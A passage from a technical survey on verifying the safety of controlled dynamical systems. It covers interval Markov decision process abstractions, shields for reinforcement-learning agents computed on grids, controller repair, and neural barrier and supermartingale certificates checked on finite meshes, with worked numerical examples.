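An interval Markov decision process gives each transition lower and upper bounds on its probability that hold for every state in the starting cell. In the table above, the transition to the cell between 0.3 and 0.4 would get the interval from 0.341 to 0.383 (the maximum occurs at the state 0.4375, which is between two rows of the table). The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes a 2015 framework of this kind by Lahijanian and colleagues and notes that it has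 a smaller one-step error than a plain Markov chain.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call a model with sets of possible transition probabilities sound if, for every state in a cell, the true probabilities belong to the cell's set. This is the probabilistic version of the covering rule. The safety calculation then takes the worst allowed probabilities at each step:

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \; \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} \gamma(s')\,p_k(s')$$

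Here $\Gamma_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed distributions for cell $s$ and action $a$, and $p_k$ is the guaranteed probability of success with $k$ steps to go.

For example, let a cell have three possible successors:

| Successor | Its guaranteed safety | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior cell | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Edge cell | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Unsafe state | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

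The worst case assigns probability 0.02 to the unsafe state, 0.08 to the edge cell and the remaining 0.90 to the interior cell. The guaranteed probability of safety is therefore 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.972. The intervals already include the error, so we don't need to subtract an error term.

Errors still build up when intervals are used. If every cell allows a probability of 0.0001 of moving to the unsafe state, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe after 10,000 steps is again 0.37. The advantage of intervals is that uncertainty loosens the bound only where it affects safety. If two successors are equally safe, uncertainty about how the probability divides between them has no effect, whereas the total variation bound counts it in full. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) argues for intervals on the practical ground that conservative error bounds force engineers to use very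 fine grids. A related tool, *StocHy* (2019), refines its interval models adaptively and can verify systems with up to 12 continuous variables.

To compute the intervals for a nonlinear system, Gracia and Lahijanian divide the range of the noise into pieces of known probability. For each piece, they compute a set that contains every state reachable from the cell. The lower bound on a transition's probability is the total probability of the pieces whose sets lie entirely in the target cell, and the upper bound is the total for the pieces whose sets overlap it.

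Giving each cell its own probability interval loses some information. In the paper's example, the noise is split into five pieces, each with probability 0.2. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on, up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No piece leads to a single cell for certain, so the lower bound for every cell is zero. The intervals therefore allow a distribution that never reaches cells 5 and 6, although the real system lands in one of them with probability at least 0.2.

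Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this by keeping the pairs. Their set-valued model gives each pair a probability of exactly 0.2 and takes the worst case only over which cell in the pair comes next. They prove that its guarantees are always at least as tight as those of the interval model on the same grid. The table compares guaranteed success probabilities with simulated ones, averaged over 100 starting cells. Success means reaching a target without entering the unsafe region. The first three rows are for simple vehicles and the last is for a heating system.

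| System | Cells | Noise pieces | Intervals: guaranteed / simulated | Set-valued: guaranteed / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 900 | 145 | 0.645 / 0.996 | 0.923 / 0.999 |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,000 | 37 | 0.048 / 0.866 | 0.411 / 0.913 |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,000 | 101 | 0.479 / 0.880 | 0.707 / 0.909 |
| Four rooms | 20,736 | 257 | 0.857 / 1.000 | 0.975 / 1.000 |

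All these guarantees are sound, but they can be too loose to be useful. In the second row, the interval model gives a guaranteed success probability of only 0.048 for a controller that succeeds in 87 per cent of simulated runs. Finer noise pieces and finer cells both improve the guarantee. For the two-variable vehicle, a grid of 5,625 cells raises the interval guarantee from 0.645 to 0.957.

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, 2023) handles noise with an unknown distribution by using samples of it to compute intervals for the model's transition probabilities, at a confidence level that the user chooses. The method works on models with hundreds of millions of transitions. The resulting guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, one can be 99 per cent confident that the intervals are correct, and if they are, the system is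 safe with probability at least 0.9.

### Guarantees without a time limit

The error bound can stay below a fixed limit however many steps are taken. If the probability of staying safe for one more step is at most $M < 1$ from every safe state, the error carried over from earlier steps shrinks by a factor of $M$ at each step. The total error then never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-M)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $M = 0.99$, the limit is 0.01.

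The safety probability shrinks by the same factor, so after 1,000 steps it is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The error bound stays small over an infinite time, but the safety probability approaches zero. Soudjani and Abate prove a similar result for their example with $a > 1$. The probability spreads out over the whole line, and the chance that the system is still in any bounded safe region falls exponentially to zero.

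A useful guarantee for unlimited time requires an absorbing set, the counterpart of a forward-invariant set for random systems. Consider the map that halves the state, with added noise $w$ and the safe region $|x| \le 1$:

$$x' = 0.5x + w$$

If $|w|$ never exceeds 0.5, the next state is always between −1 and 1, so the system is safe forever with probability 1. If $w$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the system has at least a 10⁻²³ chance of leaving at every step, so the probability that it stays safe forever is zero. However, it would take so long to leave that this hardly matters for a real machine.

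The finite model must therefore distinguish impossible transitions from rare ones. A transition whose probability interval runs from 0 to 0.000001 could be either. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this for models built from sampled trajectories. For one class of systems, enough samples ensure that every transition either has probability exactly zero or has an interval that excludes zero. The paper's procedure for general nonlinear systems, which needs a bound on the Lipschitz constant, does not ensure this.

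When the safe region contains an absorbing set, an engineer can compute the probability of reaching it before anything unsafe happens. Gracia and Lahijanian compute guarantees of this kind without a deadline. Their calculation starts from zero outside the target and rises with each iteration, so a program can stop early and still have a valid lower bound. A direct calculation of safety starts from 1 and falls, so stopping early gives a number that may be too high. (Supermartingale certificates, which use a function that never increases on average, can bound long-run safety without a finite model.)

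### Models learned as latent state spaces

A grid is impossible when the state is a camera image with thousands of pixels. A neural network can instead learn an encoder φ that maps each observation to a much smaller latent state, along with a model of how one latent state leads to the next. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar et al., 2019) shows which training losses bound the error of such a model.

Their results are about values, meaning the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its amount. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The first loss, $L_R$, is the error in the predicted reward. The second, $L_P$, is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution of the next latent state and the true one, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If these losses hold for every state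 and action, the true value $V$ and the latent value $\bar V$ satisfy

$$|V(x) - \bar V(\varphi(x))| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\bar V$. The proof is again step by step. Each step adds $L_R + \gamma K L_P$, but errors further in the future count for less, so the sum is finite.

This bound applies to safety if the only reward is −1 at the first failure, because the value is then minus the discounted probability of failure. With $L_R = 0$, $L_P = 0.001$ and $K = 1$, the error is at most 0.099 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.999 the bound rises to 0.999, which is almost uninformative because the discounted probability always lies between 0 and 1.

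The discount keeps the error finite by giving little weight to the distant future. If γ = 0.99, a system that is certain to fail at step 1,000 has a discounted failure probability of only 0.00004. Converting a discounted failure probability into an ordinary one over $N$ steps requires multiplying it by $\gamma^{-N}$, which is 2.7 for 100 steps but about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Choosing γ = 0.999 brings the factor for 1,000 steps back to 2.7, but the error bound then has 0.001 in its denominator instead of 0.01. So the error still grows with time under discounting.

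In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) learn a latent space with finitely many states, so that a model checker can analyse it. They estimate the losses from the states the agent visits and give a confidence level for the estimate. Estimating an average loss between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 2.6 million independent samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

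Nobody can check the loss at every state, so samples can bound only the average loss over the states the agent visits. A state that makes up a fraction $p$ of those visits can have a loss up to $1/p$ times that average. Suppose a car spends one step in 10,000 on ice, and the latent model predicts normal grip there. Even if this prediction is completely wrong, it adds at most 0.0001 to an average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, although the car is on ice for about 100 of every million steps.

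The states that matter most for safety are rare because a good driver seldom gets close to an accident. The average loss also depends on the controller that collected the data. If engineers use the latent model to design a new controller, it may drive on the ice far more often, especially if the model wrongly predicts that the icy road is the fastest. The old average then gives no bound for the new controller, so the engineers have to measure the losses again.

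## Shields for learning agents computed on a grid

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its behaviour changes during training, so a proof about one version of the agent may not hold for the next. A shield avoids this problem by blocking any unsafe action the agent chooses. The proof then concerns only the shield, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without a new proof.

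### Solving a game against the environment

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Every tenth of a second, the player either hits the ball or does nothing. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and not already falling fast, and each bounce reduces the ball's speed by 3 to 15 per cent. The run is unsafe if the ball comes to rest on the floor.

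The shield has to force a hit while one is still possible. Blocking only the actions that lead straight to failure would not help. A ball dropped from 10 metres may rise to only 7.2 metres after the first bounce, 5.2 after the second and 3.8 after the third. It is then too low to hit and will come to rest whatever the player does, although it still strikes the floor at more than 8 metres per second.

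The deletion procedure from the first section, with a choice of actions, finds the states that are already lost. It amounts to solving a game between two players. In each cell, the first player picks an action and the second picks any successor of the cell under that action. The first player loses if the game ever reaches a cell that is not wholly inside the safe region. Let $W_0$ be the set of cells wholly inside it. The winning cells are the largest set $W$ with

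$$W = \{\, C \in W_0 : \mathrm{Succ}_a(C) \subseteq W \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

The deletion procedure finds $W$ in finitely many rounds because the grid is finite. In a winning cell $C$, the shield then allows the actions

$$\mathrm{Allowed}(C) = \{\, a : \mathrm{Succ}_a(C) \subseteq W \,\}$$

In the ball example, most cells either have no action that is guaranteed to be safe or leave the player free to choose. The shield requires a hit only in a narrow band of cells between these two regions.

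Brorholt and colleagues state the theorem that makes such a shield valid in continuous space. If a strategy is safe in the finite game, then the continuous system is safe when each action is one the strategy allows in the cell containing the current state. As with the closed families of cells in the first section, an allowed action leads only to winning cells, where at least one action is again allowed, so the system is in a safe state at every decision time.

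The argument holds only if $\mathrm{Succ}_a(C)$ contains every cell that the system can reach from any state in $C$. Probabilities don't affect the argument, because the second player may choose any possible outcome, however unlikely.

### Shielding during or after training

Engineers can install the shield before training, so that the agent chooses only among allowed actions, or add it afterwards to correct a trained agent. In one of the 2023 experiments, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agent trained with the shield had an average score of 6,912, where lower is better. An agent that got its shield only after training scored 11,371, probably because it had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked. Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents without a shield, penalizing violations instead. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did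 not guarantee safety.

### Successors from a few simulations

Finding every successor is the hard part. For the ball, it requires deciding whether a formula about real numbers is true, which can take doubly exponential time. If the dynamics include trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore drop the theorem's condition. They place a few evenly spaced points along each axis of a cell, simulate the system from each point for one control period, and record only the cells where these simulations end. With four points per axis, a two-dimensional cell gets 16 simulations for each action. For random effects such as the ball's loss of speed, they use the worst case or treat the random quantity as another axis.

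To test a shield, they combined it with an agent that acts at random and ran a million episodes. They also computed successors rigorously with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all reachable states. These are some of their results for the ball:

| Cell width | How successors were found | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per axis | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per axis | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
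| 0.01 | 2 points per axis | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per axis | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Rigorously, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | Rigorously, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield with a proof |

The rigorous method took about 130 times as long as simulation with four points. With the longer time step, its enclosures were too loose for it to find a shield for the starting state, and it could not find one with cells of 0.02 either. The ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces is linear.

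### Why missing transitions make the game look winnable

Suppose one step of a system triples the state, the cells have width 1, and there is an obstacle between 4 and 5. States between 1 and 2 move to states between 3 and 6, so some of them land in the obstacle. But a program that simulates only the two ends of the cell finds only the successor cells 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, and labels the step safe. Simulating the midpoint, 1.5, as well would detect the obstacle, because it lands at 4.5.

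Missing transitions can only make the shield more permissive. Each one takes a move away from the second player, so it can add winning cells but never remove any. A cell wrongly marked as winning can also keep the cells that lead to it from being deleted, because they then look safe too. The spurious transitions of a sound abstraction can only make the shield more restrictive.

The true set of winning cells for a grid therefore lies between the rigorous result and the simulated one. For the ball with cells of 0.01, Brorholt and colleagues found that the two shields largely agree. An engineer who can run both computations can compare the shields to see which actions the simulated one permits without a proof.

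The same reasoning explains an odd result for the DC-DC converter, the voltage-raising circuit from an earlier section. With cells of 0.05, simulating two points per axis produced a shield, and the tests found no unsafe run. With three or four points, the program classified the starting state as unsafe. Simulated transitions are real, apart from numerical error, so a game that is lost with only some of them is also lost with all of them. Therefore, no shield on this grid can be proved safe from the starting state, and the two-point shield exists only because the simulations missed some transitions.

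That shield may still be safe in practice. A coarse grid can make the game unwinnable even when the real system is controllable, and on grids with cells of 0.02 and 0.01, every number of points produced a shield with no unsafe runs. But the only evidence that the shield is safe comes from the tests, not from the two-point game.

Brorholt and colleagues also measured how many transitions the simulations missed. They drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the next cell was on the list of successors. For cells no wider than 1, three points per axis were enough for an accuracy above 99 per cent. An accuracy of 99 per cent would still mean about 12 missed transitions in the 1,200 decisions of a two-minute run. Most missed transitions do no harm, because the missed cell usually lies next to cells the simulations found and is winning or losing along with them.

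For a system with a Lipschitz constant $L$, the covering rule makes a few simulations sound by adding a radius around each simulation's end point. If the starting points are a distance $d$ apart along each axis, a radius of $Ld/2$ is enough.

The ball has no such constant. For example, two balls might both be falling at 10 metres per second, one at a height of 1.04 metres and the other at 1.06. A tenth of a second later, the first has bounced and is rising at between 9.3 and 10.6 metres per second, while the second is still falling at 11. A sound method has to treat the two cases separately, which is partly why rigorous computation is slow for hybrid systems.

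### What a million safe runs establish

If a million independent runs contain no failure, one can be 99 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below about 0.000005 per run. This matches the 99.9995 per cent that Brorholt and colleagues give for most of their systems. For the ball they give 99.9999 per cent, which would take several million runs without a failure. A thousand machines running continuously would complete 720,000 two-minute runs a day, so the bound of 0.000005 allows almost four failures a day.

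The figure also applies only to the agent in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and so rarely need the shield to intervene. With the ball, however, a random agent may need the shield less than a trained one. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present a tool based on the same method and note that a random agent under the shield hits the ball more often than necessary. Frequent hits keep the ball's energy high, so the ball stays away from the states where the shield has to intervene.

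An agent that is penalized for every hit has a reason to wait until the last moment the shield permits, when a missing transition is most dangerous. The tool's developers also tested such an agent in 10,000 runs. It used about 35 hits per run, and no run was unsafe. This puts its failure probability below 0.00053 at the same confidence level, a bound a hundred times higher than the random agent's.

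Coshy is easier to use than the 2023 method, but weaker in that it samples random effects from their distribution instead of covering them systematically. The user chooses how many times it repeats each simulation. With 20 repetitions, the number used for the converter, there is an 82 per cent chance of missing an outcome of probability 0.01 at a given point.

The developers cite the tool's ability to handle unbounded noise as an advantage. Under Gaussian noise, however, every cell can lead to every other, including unsafe ones, so the complete game has no winning cells. The tool finds a shield for such a system only when its simulations miss the rare outcomes. That shield might keep the failure probability low, but the theorem cannot show this. The interval methods of the previous section are a better basis for a proof.

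The tool also lets users leave a variable out of the grid, in which case every simulation starts with that variable at its initial value. This is harmless for a cost counter, but the developers warn that leaving out the wrong variable can make the shield unsound.

### Better coordinates

The polar coordinates in the first section rescued a grid on which every cell had become unsafe. For the ball, the right coordinate is energy. With $p$ for height and $v$ for velocity, the energy per kilogram is

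$$e = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, and a ball with less than about 39.2 units of energy can never reach 4 metres again. On a grid of energy and velocity, a straight line therefore separates these lost states from the rest. On the original grid of height and velocity, the boundary is a parabola, which rectangular cells can follow only in small steps.

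Replacing height with energy as a coordinate reduced the number of cells Coshy needed to compute a shield for the ball from 1,430,000 to 1,300, and the computation time from 218 seconds to 5 seconds.

To find the successors of a cell on the new grid, a program converts the cell to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics there, and converts the result to the new coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that a shield for the new grid is also valid for the original system, again only if no successor is missing. Changing coordinates does not add missing transitions, and Coshy still finds successors by simulation.

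It could make the rigorous method practical, though. JuliaReach took 41 hours for 3.6 million cells with two actions each, or about 0.02 seconds for each cell and action. At that speed, 1,300 cells would take less than a minute. The actual time would probably be longer because the new cells are larger and have curved edges in the original coordinates, but even if each cell took a hundred times as long, the computation would finish in about an hour and a half. The looser enclosures might, however, leave no shield at all.

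### A safe action in every state

In a game that includes all its transitions, every winning cell has at least one allowed action. If transitions are missing, the system can land in a losing cell, where the shield allows no action. Shields that check each action against a list of rules can also leave the system with no allowed action, because the rules may conflict.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out in advance without dividing the state space into cells. Let φ stand for the safety rules, $o$ for what the agent observes, $h$ for the shield's record of past steps and $a$ for an action. The rules are realizable if

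$$\forall o \;\; \forall h \;\; \exists a : \quad \varphi(a, o, h)$$

A solver checks this before the agent runs. Because actions are continuous, the shield can then replace a forbidden action with the closest permitted one.

Their main test is a robot that measures distances to obstacles with lidar, which sends out laser beams in a fixed set of directions. One group of rules forbids any movement that would cause a collision in the next step. These rules alone made the robot swing back and forth in front of obstacles, so a further rule forbids repeating an action in the same place while that action is still in the shield's memory. For this rule, the shield sorts places and actions into groups.

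Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each of several settings and counted those in which the shield found no permitted action. With a memory of 100 steps, this happened in 336 episodes when there were 3 groups of actions and in none when there were 30, yet the solver showed that the rules with 30 groups are not realizable either. This is probably because a memory of 100 steps can hold all 30 groups, so a robot that stayed in one place long enough would run out of actions. Five hundred episodes are too few to rule out such an event, and even a failure rate of one per cent could go undetected.

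Realizability guarantees that the robot can obey the rules, but the rules may not cover every danger. Kim and colleagues included a deliberately unsafe agent that had no access to the lidar data, and it collided in 78 per cent of its runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero. When the rule against repetition was added, about one per cent of runs again ended in a collision, because an obstacle can lie between two lidar beams. More beams would prevent this. Gaps between beams and gaps between simulated points are both dangerous because the shield does not account for anything that falls into them.

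The collision rules check only one step ahead, which is enough for a robot that can stop at once. A car may already be going too fast to brake in time, so its shield needs the full game or some other way to find states from which a collision is unavoidable. The method also assumes that engineers know the part of the dynamics that matters for safety.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with dynamics that are known only approximately. It starts from a set of possible transition probabilities for each abstract state and action. It proves that a safe action always remains available and that the shield's guarantee holds for every choice of probabilities from these sets. The proof depends on the same condition as before, which here means that the sets must contain the true probabilities.

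### Controllers that are constant on each cell

A different approach is to change the agent so that a grid describes it exactly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. The controllers are logic circuits that engineers can train by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Since every state in a cell gets the same action, the analysis does not have to estimate what a neural network might do across a range of inputs.

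The plant stays continuous. As in the work of Clavière and colleagues, the program computes one box for the end of each control period and another for the motion during the period. It cuts the end-of-period box along the cell boundaries and continues with the pieces. If no box touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe, including between decisions. If the boxes at some step also lie within those of the step before, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

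When a box does touch the unsafe set, the repair method, called ReachECO, looks for a way out in four steps:

1. Try other actions for the box that leads to the violation.
2. If none of them works, go back one step and look for an action there that keeps every resulting box safe for one step longer. Repeat this as far back as necessary.
3. Combine the changes for all the failing boxes. Two boxes in the same cell may need opposite actions, such as steering left and steering right, but the controller can use only one action per cell. A solver searches for a consistent choice, and if there is none, the method goes back further.
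4. Run the analysis again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that a repaired controller is safe if the boxes contain everything they should, and that the search ends. A search that tries every action finds a safe controller on the same cells if there is one the analysis could confirm, but they call such a search "largely aspirational" because there can be so many actions.

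In the Car2D test, a car has to drive past two obstacles and makes one decision per second. The trained controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps and could not certify the controller. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed.

Simulated trajectories almost never visit some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues suggest that either the original controller had a rare fault that the simulations missed, or the boxes were too large and caused a false alarm. The test cannot show which explanation is right, and 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of half a per cent. The repair changed only 39 cells and made it unnecessary to know.

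In a cruise-control test, five other trained controllers collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. On a smaller set of starting states, giving it an exact formula for the lost states in advance reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 3.

The third test is a spacecraft that has to slow down as it approaches a dock. For the worst of three controllers, only 76 per cent of simulated runs from the starting region were safe, and the repair changed 3,309 cells. That is less than 0.001 per cent of the grid, so the grid must have more than 330 million cells. Computing a shield for the whole grid would require solving the game on all of them, whereas ReachECO examines only the boxes that the spacecraft can reach from its starting region. As a result, the guarantee covers only this controller and these starting states, and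 any retraining requires a new analysis.

### How far grids can go

Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a discrete abstraction can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They add that such models grow explosively in size, and that researchers increasingly prefer numerical methods that scale better.

A sound abstraction does not have to resemble the environment as long as it covers everything the environment can do, so the first objection is weaker than it sounds. The rigorous computation for the ball is an example. The amount of computation it requires and the risk that a sound model will be too conservative to yield any shield, as happened with cells of 0.02, are harder to dismiss.

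The growth in size is a serious limit. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes a shield from data for a system with unknown dynamics, but it is limited to finitely many actions and a few continuous variables. It attributes the limit on variables to the state explosion that affects all abstraction-based methods.

ReachECO avoids part of the problem by using the grid only for the controller, where it is exact, but its three test systems have only two to four state variables. Kresse and colleagues note that controllers of the same kind can learn to move a simulated humanoid about as well as ordinary neural networks do, so the controllers scale much further than the proofs. Manganaris and colleagues find that methods without a grid, which follow sets of states through ordinary neural networks, have also succeeded mostly on small simulated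 systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

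## Neural certificates checked at finitely many points

Shields and abstractions need a finite model of the system. A certificate is a function or set whose properties, once checked, imply that the closed loop is safe. Engineers can train a neural network as this function, and a computer then checks the properties on a finite mesh of points. The system can also be in states between those points, so the proof again needs an error bound.

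### Three kinds of certificate

Let $f(x,\pi(x))$ be the next state when the controller π acts in state $x$. In the discrete-time version of a barrier function $B$ that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, $B \le 0$ at every starting state, $B > 0$ at every unsafe state, and for some λ between 0 and 1

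$$B(f(x,\pi(x))) \le \lambda B(x) \quad \text{at every safe state } x$$

If $B$ is zero or negative now, it stays zero or negative after the next step. It therefore never becomes positive, so the system never becomes unsafe.

A Lyapunov function $v$ also proves that the system settles. It is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step from any other state in the region where $v \le c$. A trajectory that starts in this region therefore never leaves it and converges to the resting point. If the region contains no unsafe states, every trajectory that starts there is safe.

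For random systems, the counterpart is a supermartingale, a quantity that never increases on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to prove that a system reaches a target, without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least $p$. Their function $V$ is never negative and meets three conditions:

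1. $V \le 1$ at every starting state.
2. $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
3. Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, its expected value after one step is at most $V(x) - \epsilon$, for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

For $p = 0.99$, $V$ must be at least 100 at the unsafe states. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, however long the system runs. Because $V$ steadily decreases on average, it takes at most $1/\epsilon$ steps on average before the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches 100.

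### A certificate that passes every sample

Training reduces the violations of these conditions at sample points. Even if no violation remains at any of them, the system may be unsafe. Consider

$$x' = 2x + 0.005$$

with the safe region $|x| \le 1$, starting states $|x| \le 0.5$ and samples at all multiples of 0.01. From every sample, the next state lies exactly halfway between two samples. Now let $B$ be −1 throughout the safe region. Outside it, let $B$ zigzag between 1 at the samples and −1 halfway between them.

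This function passes every test. It is −1 at the starting samples and 1 at the unsafe ones. From each safe sample, the system moves to a halfway point, where $B$ is again −1. Yet if the system starts at 0.5, it leaves the safe region in one step. A neural network can easily represent such a zigzag, and if more samples are added, a finer zigzag can still pass.

The zigzag needs a slope of 400. If the Lipschitz constant of $B$ were 5, $B$ could change by at most 0.025 between a sample and the nearest halfway point, so it could not fall from 1 to −1.

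### The margin that covers the gaps

Write the condition to be proved as $g(x) \le 0$. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $g$, and let every state $x$ be within η of some mesh point $\tilde x$. Then

$$g(x) \le g(\tilde x) + L\eta$$

If $g(\tilde x) \le -L\eta$ at every mesh point, then $g(x) \le 0$ everywhere, so checking the finitely many mesh points proves the condition for all the states in between.

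For the conditions on starting and unsafe states, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the certificate alone. The decrease condition, $g(x) = V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x)$, also depends on the controller and the dynamics. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. For two states a distance η apart:

1. The controller's actions differ by at most $L_\pi\eta$.
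2. The state and action together differ by at most $(1+L_\pi)\eta$, so the next states differ by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\eta$.
3. The values of $V$ at the next states differ by at most $L_V L_f(1+L_\pi)\eta$.
4. The values of $V$ at the two original states differ by at most $L_V\eta$.

Adding the last two gives the constant for the decrease condition:

$$K = L_V\big(L_f(1+L_\pi) + 1\big)$$

If the system is random, the same bound holds for each value of the noise, and so for the average. With $L_V = 1$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 3$, $K$ is 5. The argument does not apply to systems without a Lipschitz constant, such as the bouncing ball.

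### What the mesh costs

Suppose the states lie between −1 and 1 on each axis, $L$ is 5, and the condition holds with a margin of 0.01. Then η can be at most 0.002, so the cells around the mesh points are 0.004 wide and each axis needs 500 of them. The mesh therefore has 250,000 points in two dimensions and 62.5 billion in four. At a million checks per second, checking every point takes a quarter of a second in two dimensions, 17 hours in four, and about 500 years in six.

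These figures measure distance by the largest difference along any one axis. Most work on neural certificates adds up the differences along all axes, so a cell's corner is $d$ times as far from its centre in $d$ dimensions. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the cell width by $d$. In the example, this raises the number of points to a million in two dimensions and 16 trillion in four.

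The number of points that must be checked depends on the ratio of the certificate's Lipschitz constant to its margin. Multiplying the certificate by ten leaves this ratio unchanged because both quantities grow tenfold. Žikelić and colleagues therefore penalize large Lipschitz constants during training.

### From one pendulum to 99.9999 per cent

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies the mesh argument to a learning agent whose dynamics are partly unknown. A statistical model gives a confidence interval for the next state, and the test uses the highest value of the Lyapunov function in this interval. If the function decreases by more than $K\eta$ at every mesh point in a region, the region is safe at a chosen confidence level. The agent collects new data only inside the region, which grows as the intervals shrink.

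They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a small neural-network controller, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the proven region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. But the experiment used intervals of two standard deviations, narrower than the theorem requires, because the theoretical ones were too conservative. These intervals give high confidence at each state separately but not at all states at once. If the errors are Gaussian, about 2.3 per cent of states would on average lie above the upper limit, or some 5,700 points on a mesh of 250,000.

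The test also fails close to the resting point, where the Lyapunov function can decrease only slightly. For the map that halves the state, with $v = |x|$, the decrease is $0.5|x|$ and $K$ is 1.5. The test therefore succeeds only at points more than 3η from zero. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, point out that earlier methods either assume that a neighbourhood of the resting point is stable or leave it out of the check. They instead prove that the system converges to a region around the resting point, assuming that it stays there once it arrives.

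Their method extends the mesh argument to random systems and trains the certificate in a loop. A learner proposes a network as the certificate, and a verifier tests it on the mesh with the same constant $K$ and returns any points that fail to the learner.

A year later, Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller along with the certificate and added unsafe states. They proved success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple linear system, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a robot avoiding two obstacles. All three systems have only two state variables. When they started from poorly trained controllers and kept them fixed, they found no certificate for any system. Retraining those controllers along with the certificates gave proofs for two of the systems, with probabilities of 96.7 and 80.9 per cent, but not for the pendulum.

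Higher probabilities make the certificate steeper. It has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least $1/(1-p)$ at the unsafe ones, so if these are a distance $D$ apart,

$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right)$$

In the pendulum test, $D$ is 0.3, so the constant must be at least 39 for a probability of 92.1 per cent and at least 3.3 million for 99.9999 per cent.

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the logarithm of the certificate. The rise is then $\ln(1/(1-p))$, and the minimum constant for 99.9999 per cent falls from 3.3 million to 46. An error in the logarithm multiplies the certificate by a factor, so the allowance for the gaps is small wherever the certificate is small. In one of their examples, the mesh can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis. They report proofs with probabilities up to 99.9999 per cent.

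### Where the constants come from

Nobody can efficiently compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large neural network, so verifiers use upper bounds. The simplest bound multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer, as if the worst case in one layer always fed the worst case in the next. Badings and colleagues show how loose this bound can be, using a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The simple bound is 10. Weighting each hidden unit by its effect on the output reduces it to 6, and also accounting for the activation function being partly linear reduces it to 4, the exact value for this network. A constant 2.5 times smaller permits cells 2.5 times wider, which in four dimensions means about 1/39 as many points.

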